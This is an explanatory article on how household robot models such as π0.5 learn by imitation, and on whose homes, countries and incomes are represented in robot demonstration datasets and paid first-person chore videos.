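# Whose homes and habits household robots are trained on

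## What data does a household robot learn from?

Household robots are meant to do chores in ordinary homes. Robot vacuum cleaners have been on sale for more than twenty years. Robots with arms, which have to handle whatever objects a home contains, are newer and depend far more on learned behaviour. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) describes NEO, a home robot from 1X whose hands have touch sensing and force control, but which still needs reliable autonomy before it can manage everyday chores.

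Engineers used to train a separate controller for each robot, task and setting. Many now build embodied foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data to control a robot or plan its actions across many tasks. A common type is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, traces the term to Google's RT-2 of July 2023. Less than two years later, VLAs were cleaning kitchens in homes absent from their training data.

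A household robot's model learns what a sink looks like and where cups belong from recordings rather than written rules. Particular people made those recordings in particular places, so it matters whose homes they show.

### From an instruction to a movement

*π0.5* (Black, Brown et al., 2025) describes a vision-language-action model (VLA) of the same name from the company Physical Intelligence. Its robots have two arms with simple grippers on a wheeled base, and four cameras: one facing forward, one facing backward and one on each wrist. The model receives the camera images, an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink", and the robot's own configuration, including its joint angles and the height of its torso.

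The model's vision encoder divides each image into small patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers. Another component converts the words into numbers too. A language model then processes both together, so it can relate the word "cup" to the patches that show a cup.

The first output is text. From the images and the instruction, the model predicts a subtask, say "pick up the cup". A smaller part of the network, the action expert, then takes the images and the subtask and produces a chunk of movement: 50 successive targets, each made up of 18 or 19 numbers for the arms, grippers, torso and wheels. At 50 targets a second, a chunk covers about one second. The cameras supply fresh images, the next chunk follows, and once the gripper holds the cup the subtask changes to placing it in the sink. Black and colleagues write this as a product of two probabilities:

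p(movement, subtask | images, instruction) = p(movement | images, subtask) × p(subtask | images, instruction)

The household's instruction appears only in the second factor, so it can affect the arms' movement only through the subtask text. Other VLAs, including RT-2, go from images and the instruction to movement without a subtask.

An unfamiliar home can cause errors at any of these stages. The encoder may produce nearly the same numbers for a washing-up basin as for a cooking pot. The subtask may suit a different kitchen but not this one. Even if the subtask is sensible, the robot's grip may slip off an unfamiliar handle.

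### Learning by copying

VLAs get most of their movement skill from imitation learning, which means training on demonstrations. A demonstration is a recorded example of a task being done, with the images and the movements that the model is trained to copy. Each recorded moment *i* has an observation oᵢ (images and joint positions), an instruction ℓᵢ and the action aᵢ that the demonstrator took. Han, Vanniasinghe and colleagues (2025), in *Ratatouille*, use the simplest form of the method for a robot that drives among pedestrians. With a written instruction added, training looks for the model settings θ that make this average as small as possible:

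L(θ) = (1/N) · Σᵢ ‖ f(oᵢ, ℓᵢ; θ) − aᵢ ‖²

Here f is the action the model predicts, the double bars measure its distance from the demonstrated action, and N is the number of recorded moments. π0.5 uses other measures of error. One rewards the model for giving high probability to the demonstrated movement, and another trains it to turn random noise into that movement step by step. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, point out that all such variants are limited because training covers only the situations in the demonstrations.

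Suppose 98% of the recorded moments come from one type of kitchen, A, and 2% from another, B. The average error is then 0.98 × (error in A) + 0.02 × (error in B). Halving the error in B from 0.40 to 0.20 lowers the average by 0.004, the same as lowering the error in A by about 0.0041. If the dataset has no B kitchens, their weight is zero, so the model's behavior in them doesn't affect the average. The same is true of any object or layout missing from the data.

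Nothing in the imitation objective checks how the robot behaves in situations outside its training data. The robot may still succeed there, because models generalise from things that look or behave alike. Black and colleagues report that π0.5 consistently succeeded at a variety of tasks in three real homes outside its training set. The objective also has no term for what a household wants. By definition, the demonstrator's action is correct and any departure from it is an error.

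Distribution shift occurs when the situations a model meets in use differ from those it was trained on. This can happen because a new home contains different things or because the robot makes mistakes. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, describes how small prediction errors build up until the robot reaches states that the expert demonstrating the task rarely or never visited. Its predictions are worse there, so it drifts further, which *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) calls compounding errors. The two causes can also combine. In a kitchen, an unfamiliar cup handle can lead to a slightly crooked grasp, which leaves the cup at an angle that no demonstration contains.

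Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced DAgger, a standard method for correcting a learner's mistakes, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). The learner acts, an expert supplies the right action for each state it reaches, and engineers add these corrections to the dataset and retrain. They tested it on video games, where an expert is easy to provide. In homes, the method can correct a robot's behaviour only where someone has placed a robot and paid a person to supply the corrections.

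### Four sources of data

Kadam and Parsa arrange training data in layers, from abundant but generic material at the bottom to scarce recordings from the target robot at the top. A single model usually draws on several layers. *Qwen-VLA* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports the mix for one model: 74.2% robot manipulation recordings, 6.0% first-person human video, 3.7% the team's own simulated data and about 8.5% images with text, with navigation data making up nearly all the rest. These figures understate the model's use of simulated data and of images with text, because some of the robot recordings are simulated and the model starts from a vision-language model already trained on large amounts of images and text.

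A model learns what things are called and what they look like from web data, which includes captioned photographs and questions and answers about pictures. This data contains no forces, timing or robot commands. When researchers trained π0.5 without web data, it did about as well at chores in mock homes as the version trained with it, but significantly worse at following instructions about kinds of object missing from its robot data.

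The places and incomes represented in the pictures depend on who takes, uploads and captions them, and in which language. If most images captioned "stove" show built-in electric hobs, a model trained on them will match the word poorly to a charcoal burner. Researchers have checked for such gaps with Dollar Street, a set of photographs of household items from homes around the world, labelled with country and monthly income.

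A gap in a vision encoder need not carry over to a robot unchanged, however, because the training method affects how much web knowledge survives, gaps included. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* that robots scored 0% when the web-trained part of the model stayed frozen and only the new robot parts learned. Training everything together in the usual way damaged what the model already knew. When told to put a spoon in a bin, the robot grabbed a piece of rubbish instead. The researchers' fix shields the web-trained part from the action expert's training signal while still adapting it to robot data.

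**Egocentric video** is first-person footage from a camera on the head or in glasses, showing the wearer's hands at work. Unlike a photograph, it shows the order of steps and how hands approach and turn an object. It still lacks robot commands, so engineers estimate the position of the wrist and fingers in each frame and convert the motion into movements a robot hand can make. Gao and colleagues cite a model pretrained on 20,854 hours of such video, whose success rate on a robot hand with 22 joints was about 54 percentage points higher than without that pretraining. The method also needed footage aligned to the robot.

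Use of footage from cameras that people wear is growing. *UniWAM* (2026), a model that predicts future camera images as well as actions, draws on about 5,000 hours of it. The content depends on who wears the camera, and somebody has to recruit the wearers, supply the equipment and get consent to film inside a home. The footage records habits as well as skills. A person who washes dishes under a running tap demonstrates a different task from one who uses two basins.

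Most robot demonstrations come from teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot by remote control, often by moving a matching pair of arms that the robot copies. Teleoperation provides the most direct data available because it pairs what the robot's cameras recorded with the commands that produced the movement, but this data is slow and expensive to collect. The π0.5 model was trained on about 400 hours of mobile robots doing chores in about 100 homes, and 97.6% of the examples in its first training phase came from other sources.

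A handheld gripper is a cheaper option. The demonstrator does the chore with a robot-style gripper that has a camera attached, so no robot is needed. The recordings transfer fairly directly to robots with the same gripper, but they miss anything the person does with the other hand or the rest of the body.

Logistics affect where data is collected, because someone has to carry the equipment into each home, find room for it and power it. Black and colleagues say that they reached a wider range of homes with arms fixed to a surface than with mobile robots, because the fixed arms were lighter and easier to transport. Teams can cover more places by pooling their data, as in DROID, a dataset recorded at many sites, but they are still limited to places where they can work. Income matters too, if only because a large wheeled robot needs floor space.

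**Simulated houses.** In a simulator, a virtual robot can attempt a task thousands of times without breaking anything, and the software labels every object automatically. But the physics is approximate. Gao and colleagues describe a household simulator in which dirt disappears when the right tool touches it, so the robot doesn't have to scrub.

Designers can use simulation to add missing kinds of homes, but only if they choose to include the right floor plans, furniture and chores. A large simulated dataset may still cover few kinds of homes. The Qwen Team generated about 7.2 million robot movements, over 14,000 hours' worth, without rendering any scenes. Its visual simulation data used 20 tabletop scenes, varied with about 1,000 table textures. That variety helps a robot cope with a new table, but it doesn't add any kitchens where people cook at floor level.

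### Counting whose homes are in the data

Any of these could create an imbalance. Checking whether one exists requires counting how much of the data comes from each group. A simple measure is the representation ratio, which is a group's share of a dataset divided by its share of the world's population or households. A ratio of 1 means the two shares are equal.

In a hypothetical dataset of 200 kitchens, Country A supplies 120, or 60%, and has 5% of the world's households. The ratio of its share of kitchens to its share of households is 60 ÷ 5 = 12. Country B supplies 20 kitchens, or 10%, and has 20% of the world's households, so its ratio is 0.5.

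The ratio depends on what one counts. If B's 20 kitchens account for 400 of the dataset's 1,000 hours, its ratio by hours is 2, so B is overrepresented by hours but underrepresented by kitchens. Datasets also differ in how they count scenes (distinct places, such as one kitchen), and Kadam and Parsa complain that many papers describe their training data in incompatible units or give no quantity. Even a ratio of 1 doesn't mean that a robot will work, because a small country's proportional share of 200 kitchens may round to zero.

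Comparing households by income takes more care than comparing them by country. Converting earnings at the market exchange rate is misleading because the same money buys more in some places than in others. Adjusting income for purchasing power corrects for this. If a family earns 20,000 units of its currency a month and the exchange rate is 50 units to the dollar, its converted income is $400. But if goods that cost $100 in the United States cost 2,500 units locally, then 25 units buy locally what a dollar buys in the United States, and the adjusted income is $800. The adjustment is based on a broad basket of goods, so it can overstate a family's access to imported appliances, which may sell at close to world prices.

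A dataset could span forty countries and show only their richer homes, because homes vary with both country and income. A wealthy home in Nairobi may have the same fitted oven as a wealthy home in Oslo, while a poor home a few streets away has a single burner. Families in Osaka and Chicago with the same purchasing power may still differ over where they take off their shoes and what they consider a stove.

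### Two kinds of mismatch

A robot has a performance mismatch if it fails at a task more often in one kind of home than in another. Suppose a robot trained in one set of homes goes to work in another, where it is told to put a cup in the sink. It might do this reliably in kitchens with a steel sink under a tap, but often leave the cup on the counter in homes where the family washes up in a plastic tub on the floor.

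A preference mismatch occurs when the robot completes a task in a way the household does not want. For example, some Jewish families who keep kosher have two sinks, one for dishes used with meat and one for dishes used with milk. When a robot puts dishes in a sink, Black and colleagues give it one point for picking up each dish and one for placing it in the sink. A robot that put a cup with milk dregs in the meat sink would still earn full marks.

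The two problems also need different remedies. More recordings from homes with washing-up tubs should help with the first. For the second, more recordings from homes with a single sink would only reinforce the wrong habit, and even recordings from other kosher kitchens would not show the robot which sink is which in this one. The family has to tell it, and a model built like π0.5 then has to keep that information when it turns the instruction into a subtask.

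## Where were the robot demonstrations recorded?

The largest open collections of robot demonstrations come mainly from institutions in the United States, China and Japan. Where researchers describe the rooms, most are laboratories, offices or purpose-built sets, and some are homes that people live in. None of the teams reports household income, so nobody can tell from the data how many of the homes were poor.

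Companies also train on private recordings, such as those Physical Intelligence made in homes for π0.5. Outsiders can't check where those homes are, though they can at least partly check the open collections.

### Laboratories and toy kitchens

*Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) combined 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories into a single format. The pool has more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot at 21 institutions. The paper's author list has 46 affiliations in ten countries. More than half of the affiliations are American, and none is in Africa, South Asia or Latin America. Some authors may not have contributed recordings, so the list is only a rough guide to where the robots were.

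Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues (2024), in *DROID*, counted only 311 scenes in the pool's million recordings, and described most robot training data of the time as coming from controlled, lab-like settings. A team that trains on the pool may use much less of it. For the model in *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026), researchers kept about 600 hours from three of the datasets, which together have at most 27 scenes by the DROID team's count.

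Up to 24 of the 27 environments are in BridgeData V2, a dataset from researchers at UC Berkeley, Stanford, Google DeepMind and Carnegie Mellon. People teleoperated the robot for 50,365 of its 60,096 recordings, and a simple program produced the rest. Walke, Black and colleagues (2023) report in *BridgeData V2* that most of the data comes from seven toy kitchens with various combinations of sinks, stoves and microwaves. The other environments include tabletops, separate toy sinks and a toy laundry machine.

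*Bridge Data* (2021), which describes an earlier version, explains that the team used children's play kitchens because they are cheap, sturdy and small enough to suit a small robot arm. The team recorded seven of its ten environments at UC Berkeley and the other three at the University of Pennsylvania. Toy kitchens were a sensible choice for a group that wanted other laboratories to copy its setup, but a robot trained on them learns little about real kitchens in either place.

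### Moving one robot between many buildings

To get robots out of the laboratory, the DROID team mounted the same model of arm on height-adjustable desks with wheels and ran each setup from a single power cable. Over 12 months, 50 people at 13 institutions in North America, Asia and Europe recorded 76,000 successful demonstrations, or 350 hours, across 564 scenes in 52 buildings. The collectors chose their own scenes and tasks, and typically moved on after about 20 minutes.

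A scene in DROID is much smaller than a home. One kitchen can supply several scenes, with the robot facing the refrigerator, then the sink, then the stove. DROID averages about 11 scenes per building. If no building contained more than one home, the dataset would show fewer than 52 homes, because some of its 52 buildings are offices. The number could be higher if some of the buildings are blocks of flats. Khazatsky and colleagues used an image model, GPT-4V, to sort the scenes into types such as home kitchen, bedroom and industrial office. They chart the results by room type but don't report the number of homes.

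The demonstrations are also spread unevenly across scenes. For one experiment, the team selected the 20 scenes with the most demonstrations. These scenes held 7,362 demonstrations, about a tenth of the dataset, though they were under 4% of its scenes.

DROID's recording sites were less widely spread than "North America, Asia and Europe" suggests. The appendix doesn't give the number of scenes recorded at each site, but it lists 52 data collectors, slightly more than the 50 in the main text, and the author list gives their affiliations. Of these, 47 belonged to American institutions, including 15 at Stanford, 10 at UC Berkeley and 9 at the University of Washington. Two were at the University of Montreal, two at KAIST in South Korea and one at the University of Edinburgh. If people recorded near where they worked, all of DROID's Asian demonstrations came from South Korea and all of its European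 ones from Edinburgh.

### Purpose-built rooms

A team can build mock rooms for its robots instead of taking them to real homes. *AgiBot World Colosseo* (2025) describes a 4,000-square-metre facility where about 100 two-armed robots worked in mock homes, shops, factories, restaurants and offices. AgiBot, a Chinese robot maker, ran the project with three research institutions in Shanghai and Hong Kong. They collected 1,001,552 demonstrations, totalling 2,976 hours, in 106 scenes. That is more than eight times as many hours as DROID has, in about a fifth as many scenes, and only some of AgiBot's scenes are domestic.

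AgiBot says all the data in its 2026 release comes from real environments, including homes, which would make it quite different from the earlier dataset of nearly the same name.

*RoboMIND 2.0* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025), from the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics and Peking University, reports 310,000 demonstrations from six kinds of robot, totalling over 1,000 hours. All were recorded in a "unified and standardized experimental environment". The paper classes 52% of the tasks as domestic, but this includes supermarkets. Kitchens, living rooms and children's rooms account for 43%. In about 290,000 of the demonstrations, the robot worked at a table without moving around the room.

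### The largest collections of 2026

The largest open dataset by hours of robot work is Japanese. For *AIRoA MoMa*, Takanami, Khrapchenkov and colleagues (2026) recorded over 80,000 hours with 56 Toyota robots at eight sites, and released 5,025 hours from five of those sites as AIRoA MoMa 5k. Two sites supplied 91% of the released recordings.

Home tasks take up 36% of the hours in a larger internal collection covering the same 75 tasks, while shop tasks take up 55%. The robots spent 2,222 hours dealing with items that had fallen inside shelves and 45 hours on a dishwasher routine. The team says it recorded in household and kitchen settings but doesn't say whether anyone lived there.

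In the United States, Allshire, Singh and colleagues released ABC-130K, a dataset of 134,806 demonstrations totaling 3,553 hours, with their paper *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026). Its 195 tasks include folding boxes and taking credit cards out of wallets. The researchers come from UC Berkeley, MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Amazon and the company XDOF. They publish anonymous operator codes and timestamps, but neither identifies a home.

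A dataset can contain many hours of demonstrations without covering many homes. *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026) reports 532 hours of robot housework from four settings: a folding station, a washing machine, a sofa and a laundry basket. Some larger datasets use no robot. *RxBrain* (2026), for example, draws on RealOmni-Open, which has over 13,000 hours of household work that people recorded with handheld grippers.

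The table uses each team's own figures, except that the scene count for Open X-Embodiment comes from the DROID team.

| Dataset | Size | Countries of the institutions | Scenes | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open X-Embodiment | Over 1 million recordings | Ten countries, with over half of affiliations in the US | 311 | Mostly lab-like rooms |
| BridgeData V2 | 60,096 recordings | US | 24 | Mostly seven toy kitchens |
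| DROID | 76,000 demonstrations, 350 hours | Mostly US; also Canada, UK, South Korea | 564 | Homes, offices and other rooms in 52 buildings |
| AgiBot World (2025) | 1,001,552 demonstrations, 2,976 hours | China | 106 | Mock rooms in one facility |
| RoboMIND 2.0 | 310,000 demonstrations, over 1,000 hours | China | Seven types of scene | Standardised experimental environment |
| ABC-130K | 134,806 demonstrations, 3,553 hours | US | Unclear | Unclear |
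| AIRoA MoMa 5k | 1,184,259 recorded steps, 5,025 hours | Japan | Five sites | Home, shop and warehouse tasks; unclear whether in real homes |

The scene counts are only roughly comparable. Walke and colleagues list 50 environments for RH20T, an older dataset, while the DROID team lists seven scenes for it. Papers also misreport each other's figures. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* credits DROID with 86 environments, but 86 is its number of tasks.

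### A ratio for institutions, not for homes

DROID's author list gives enough information for a rough representation ratio. It has 15 institutions, 12 of them American if Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, counts as American. The United States has about 4.2% of the world's people, so its ratio is:

(12 ÷ 15) ÷ 0.042 ≈ 19

Treating Google DeepMind as British lowers this ratio to about 17, while counting the 52 named collectors instead of institutions raises it to about 22. India has nearly 18% of the world's people, but its ratio is zero whether we count institutions or collectors.

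American homes may be overrepresented roughly 19 times, but this calculation doesn't show that. Only 13 institutions took part in the collection, so some of the 15 may have recorded nothing. Those that took part may have contributed very different amounts, and some of their scenes are offices.

The institution, the operator and the robot can also be in different places. Takanami and colleagues describe operators who steer robots from remote centres over a private network, so a robot may not be in the city where its operator was hired. In a 2026 CNN report, *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*, Yang describes a Californian firm that receives household video from 71 countries. If recordings were counted by the location of the company's head office, all of that video would be classed as American.

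Homes in the same country differ in income and customs, so we can infer little about a household from its country, even when the country is right. The ratio could therefore make the homes look more uniform and less rich than they are.

Researchers probably start with homes they can easily get into, such as their own and their friends'. The DROID team tested a robot on cooking lentils in one author's kitchen. That test was separate from the dataset, but people recording demonstrations also need to find homes to use.

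### Why the recordings cluster in a few countries

Cost partly explains where the demonstrations were recorded. The arm in the original Bridge Data cost $2,900, and the full setup for BridgeData V2 cost about $4,000, which many university laboratories can afford. Allshire and colleagues put the price of AgiBot's robot at $30,000, so a fleet of 100 would cost an outside buyer about $3 million, not including operators or a building.

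The DROID team chose its robot arm partly because most of the participating institutions already had one. This choice made it much easier to record the same kind of data at 13 institutions, but it also favoured places that had already bought research robots.

Most of the money for the recordings comes from national funders and large companies. DROID's backers include the Toyota Research Institute, the US Office of Naval Research, the US National Science Foundation and public research funders in Britain and Canada. AIRoA's work was supported by a Japanese government programme whose stated aims include strengthening Japan's own AI development. These funders have no obvious reason to pay for recordings in Lagos or Dhaka.

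In China, the state is paying for entire robot training centres. Yang reports that the country has announced plans for at least 60. An analyst quoted in the article says that most of the humanoid robots mass-produced in China so far have gone to training and research. Some of the announced centres may not be operating yet, and the data they produce may have little to do with homes. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Over 10,000 Square Meters* describes a centre billed as the country's largest, where robots clean tabletops and sort rubbish but also return empty boxes to storage, sort materials and package products. The centre generates over 6 million data points a year. If the other centres follow the same model, China's share of robot data could grow quickly without including many more Chinese homes.

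With a central facility, a team also doesn't have to carry a robot from home to home, and staff can keep the robots running all day. *OSCAR* (2026), which trains on both robot and human recordings, points out that a head-mounted camera is much easier to set up than a robot rig, so one person can record in many homes.

Companies may also prefer data from the places where they expect to sell. Ravi Rajalingam, whose company sells first-person video for training robots, told CNN that some customers pay more for footage from American households because they expect Americans to buy robots first. This preference should be at least as strong for robot demonstrations, because they cost more to collect than video.

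### What a mock kitchen teaches

Whoever builds a mock kitchen has to decide what belongs in a kitchen. For the toy kitchens in BridgeData V2, the toy manufacturers made much of that decision. The collectors could record only tasks that the fixtures allowed, such as opening a drawer or putting a utensil in the sink. If none of the toy kitchens had a charcoal burner, for example, nobody could record a demonstration of tending one.

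At larger facilities, staff make more decisions about how tasks are recorded. In *AgiBot World Colosseo*, staff first try out each task and set a standard for recording it. Skilled operators then arrange the scene and carry out the task to that standard, and annotators check every recording against it. Recordings in which an operator makes a mistake and recovers can stay in the dataset, and they make up about 1% of it. But a recording might fail the check if the operator clears a table in a different order from the standard, even if many families do it that way.

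The choice of rooms also reflects the builders' surroundings. AgiBot's mock homes include bedrooms, kitchens, living rooms and balconies. Balconies are an obvious choice in Shanghai, where many people dry their washing on them, but a team in Texas might have built a garage instead.

Hou and colleagues wanted to compare six kinds of robot, and they say that a uniform setting "minimizes noise and bias introduced by environmental variations". That makes sense for a comparison, but those variations are much of what a robot needs to learn to work in strangers' homes.

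Recording in real homes removes some of these decisions, because the family has already chosen the furniture, but it doesn't remove all of them. DROID's collectors were encouraged to pick cluttered scenes with many objects, which would tend to exclude a nearly bare room. The labels also have assumptions built in. The instructions to GPT-4V describe a living room as a place with couches, armchairs, coffee tables and televisions, and a bedroom as a room with a bed. A room where a family sits on floor cushions by day and rolls out bedding at night fits neither description. The researchers reviewed samples that the model marked "other", but they might not notice a room that it had put in the wrong category.

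### Homes that are absent and homes that nobody recorded

DROID's collectors worked on three continents, and the dataset includes no homes in Africa or South America. The 2025 version of AgiBot World was recorded in a single purpose-built facility, so its bedrooms are not in anyone's home.

Other datasets don't include enough information to tell what kinds of homes, if any, were recorded. DROID's metadata include the building's name, the collector's code and the type of scene, but not the country or the household's income. A collector may well have recorded in a poor household, but the metadata wouldn't show it. Even the income wouldn't show what the kitchen looked like, since a graduate student in a rented flat can have a low income and a fitted oven. AIRoA MoMa 5k labels every recording with a site and a robot, but not with whether the site is a home, a shop or a mock apartment.

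Simple bounds show how much this matters. Suppose a dataset has N homes and a group makes up a share p of the world's households. If k of the homes definitely belong to the group and another u have no label, the group's representation ratio must lie between these two values:

k ÷ (N × p) and (k + u) ÷ (N × p)

For the poorest half of the world's households, p = 0.5. DROID has no income labels, so k = 0 and u = N, and the ratio could be anything from 0, if no home in the dataset is in that half, to 2, if all of them are. A value near 0 is far more likely because 47 of the 52 named collectors worked at American institutions, but that is a judgement based on who the collectors were, and the metadata alone can't support it.

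Some of the gaps would be easy to narrow. The DROID team grouped scenes by robot, laboratory and building to remove duplicates, so it could already publish a count of scenes per laboratory, which in most cases would also show the country. Income is harder because someone would have to go back and ask the households.

With AIRoA's site labels, researchers can already train a robot on some sites and test it on one left out, as Takanami and colleagues suggest. If the robot did worse there, they would know that the new site had caused trouble. But without a description of the site, they couldn't tell whether the cause was a poorer home, a differently arranged kitchen or bad lighting.

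## Whose chores are in the first-person videos?

First-person video comes from far more homes than robot demonstrations do, because people can film their own chores without a robot in the house. Universities and large technology companies made the best-known research collections, partly with volunteers they already knew. Since 2025, data companies have also paid thousands of people to film their chores. Many of them live in India, but many of the companies buying the footage are American and expect to sell robots to Americans first.

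### The research collections

*Scaling Egocentric Vision* (Damen, Doughty and colleagues, 2018) introduced EPIC-KITCHENS, 55 hours of video that 32 people recorded in their own kitchens in 2017. Fifteen of them lived in Bristol, eight in Toronto, eight in Catania and one in Seattle. The researchers worked at universities in the first three cities, so all but one participant lived near someone on the team. But the participants were of ten nationalities and described their actions afterwards in five languages. They were unpaid and filmed every visit to the kitchen for three days, without being told what to cook or clean.

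For *Ego4D* (Grauman, Westbury and colleagues, 2021), fourteen teams in nine countries gave head-mounted cameras to 931 people and recorded 3,670 hours of daily life, including work, sport and shopping as well as housework.

| Country | Hours | People filming | Who they were and where they filmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Over 1,350 | About 385 | Households and friends near three universities, tradespeople around Pittsburgh, and 206 people in Facebook's staged rooms |
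| India | 660 | 138 | People recruited by local coordinators in five states |
| Saudi Arabia | 453 | 66 | Members of one university community, all on its compound |
| Italy | 359 | 57 | At first, relatives and friends of a research group in Catania |
| Colombia | 302 | 77 | One university's members, with their families and friends |
| United Kingdom | 262 | 82 | People who answered social media and university adverts |
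| Japan | 141 | 81 | Temporary agency workers, who cooked at home or did crafts in a laboratory |
| Singapore | 51 | 40 | Residents, mostly at social events |
| Rwanda | Part of about 150 recorded | 14 | Craftspeople and daily workers in Kigali |

(The figures for individual sites add up to 940 people, slightly more than the total in the paper.)

India has about 18% of the hours of footage and nearly 18% of the world's people, so its representation ratio is almost exactly 1. Its ratio in DROID was zero. The United States has at least 37% of the hours and 4.2% of the world's people, a ratio of about 9. China has no recording site.

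India's ratio is easy to overinterpret. Only some of the Indian footage shows housework, since the 36 activities it covers include making bricks by hand and making egg cartons. Of the 138 people filming, 108 described themselves as Southern Indian and 94 were men, although women do most of the housework in India.

Saudi Arabia supplied 12% of the hours, roughly 30 times its share of the world's population, but only three of the 66 people who filmed there were born in the country. All 66 filmed on the grounds of KAUST, a research university with a golf course and two beaches. In the United States, Facebook filmed 206 people in staged apartments and mock shops inside its laboratories, where they cooked, watched television and pretended to pay bills.

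To decide what daily life includes, Grauman and colleagues consulted a US government survey of how people spend their time. Their examples include yard work, walking the dog and getting the car fixed. Most participants could still choose which of their own activities to film, and the team in Kigali tried to record tasks the way Rwandans usually do them, such as washing clothes by hand.

The researchers acknowledge that participants generally lived in cities or college towns. Their demographic tables list ethnic group, nationality or country of birth, but not income, so poor homes are as hard to count in these videos as in the robot datasets.

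At 829 hours, Apple's EgoDex is about 15 times as long as EPIC-KITCHENS, but it shows much less of anyone's home. For *EgoDex*, Hoque, Huang and colleagues (2025) had people wear Apple's Vision Pro headset while they did 194 tasks at tables, from folding laundry to tying shoelaces. The headset tracked the joints of every finger, which is valuable for training robot hands. Hoque and colleagues describe the setting only as tabletop environments, acknowledge that the backgrounds vary little, and suggest using image-generating models to add variety afterwards. Such a model could put a different kitchen behind the table, but the person would still fold the shirt in the same way.

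### Paid filming

The commercial collections are far larger. Micro1, a company in Palo Alto, California, has about 4,000 people filming in 71 countries, and Yang reports that they send it more than 160,000 hours of video a month. That averages about 40 hours each, in line with the company's minimum of 10 hours a week. Micro1 collects more video in a day than Ego4D contains.

Yang doesn't report how many of the 4,000 people film in each of the 71 countries. An even spread would put about 56 in each, but the company's count of 71 would also be accurate if 3,930 people lived in one country and one person lived in each of the other 70.

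Marco Wang, an analyst at the research firm Interact Analysis, told Yang that this work pays between $5 and $20 an hour, depending on the region. In India it can pay less. *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India* (Hadid, 2026) reports that men and women across the country are recording domestic jobs. One of them, a 25-year-old housewife in Chennai, films herself slicing mangoes for 250 rupees (just over two dollars) an hour, according to *Folding clothes, making coffee and sandwich* (2026), an AFP report in Dawn. She sends her videos to Objectways, a data company with offices in India and the United States. Objectways pays $2.50 per usable hour for filming at home, according to *Where AI is creating jobs for humans* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star.

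Low pay is one reason so much filming happens in poorer countries. Ravi Rajalingam, founder of Objectways, told Yang that Americans can cost three times as much per hour as people in India or Vietnam. Wang has seen Japanese and South Korean businesses set up data collection in Southeast Asia, also for cheaper labour.

Paid footage also comes from homes outside the West, but customers decide much of what people film, and 90% of Objectways' customers are based in the United States. The head of the company told AFP that their requests include folding clothes, making coffee and making sandwiches. A woman in Chennai might therefore film herself making a sandwich in an Indian kitchen because an American customer requested it.

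Objectways also films some of the Indian footage in mock apartments, where staff change the wallpaper after several thousand hours to give clients variety. AFP met a 21-year-old engineering graduate there who folds towels on nearly every part of the same bed. She records about 90 videos a day, each about four minutes long. At that rate of six hours a day, she could record as much video as all 32 people in EPIC-KITCHENS in a little over nine days.

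### Where home robots are on sale

Whether it makes sense to favour American homes depends partly on where the robots will be used. In late 2026 few home robots with arms were on sale, and the leading offers were aimed at the United States.

1X sells its NEO robot for $20,000 or rents it for $499 a month. In July, Mielnik (2026) wrote in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* that NEO would reach American homes at the end of the year and that human operators would control it at first. According to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), NEO was already on sale in October, and an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset steered it. Hale (2026) describes it in *Humanoid Robot Price 2026* as shipping to American homes, but it's unclear how many have arrived.

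Its nearest rival is further from delivery. Tuesday Labs, a New York startup, is taking $200 deposits for Voxel, a two-legged robot that should also cost about $20,000. The company plans its first American deliveries for 2028 or later, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of robotics news. Tesla has begun producing its Optimus humanoid in California, and HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* lists it as shipping in 2027.

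Homes are still a small part of the humanoid business. According to HumanoidMegaHub, Counterpoint Research counted more than 38,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first three quarters of 2026, with theme parks, shops and other public venues accounting for most of the recent growth. Many humanoids may be idle. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), the founder of the robotics company LinkerBot estimated that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 and that only a few thousand of them were working.

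The housewife in Chennai told AFP that she might get a robot one day. At $2.50 an hour, she would need 8,000 hours of accepted video to buy a NEO. Renting one would cost about twice what Objectways pays entry-level office staff in Karur, the small city in southern India where Rajalingam started the company.

### Should companies film their first customers' homes?

Rajalingam thinks variety matters but says that "it depends where you are going to place your robots first". He told Yang that Indian kitchens and brooms are very different from American ones. Some of his customers pay extra for American footage.

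This argument has some force because a robot trained by imitation usually does best in situations like those in its training data. If a company can afford only so many hours of video and its first thousand customers all live in the United States, an hour of video from an American kitchen will probably prevent more failures than an hour from an Indian one. If its robots fail those customers, the company may go out of business before it can sell any in India.

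The argument weakens once a company expects even modest sales elsewhere, because each extra hour from the same country tends to add less than the one before. Suppose that failures in a country's homes halve whenever the hours filmed there quadruple, and that video from one country doesn't help in another. A company expects to sell 90% of its robots in the United States and 10% in India, and pays three times as much for an American hour. If *h* stands for hours of video, its average failure rate is proportional to:

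0.9 ÷ √h(US) + 0.1 ÷ √h(India)

For a fixed budget, this is lowest when about a third of the hours come from India, which costs about 14% of the budget. The assumptions are only illustrative, and real footage from one country probably helps somewhat in others. But if the company expects no sales in India, the best number of Indian hours in this calculation is zero. The result therefore depends heavily on which future customers a company counts and how far ahead it looks.

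Training data can affect later products as well as the first, because it stays in use for years. In 2026 the Qwen team was still using toy-kitchen recordings released in 2023. A company that later builds a cheaper robot for India may well start from the model it built for America, including whatever that model learned about kitchens.

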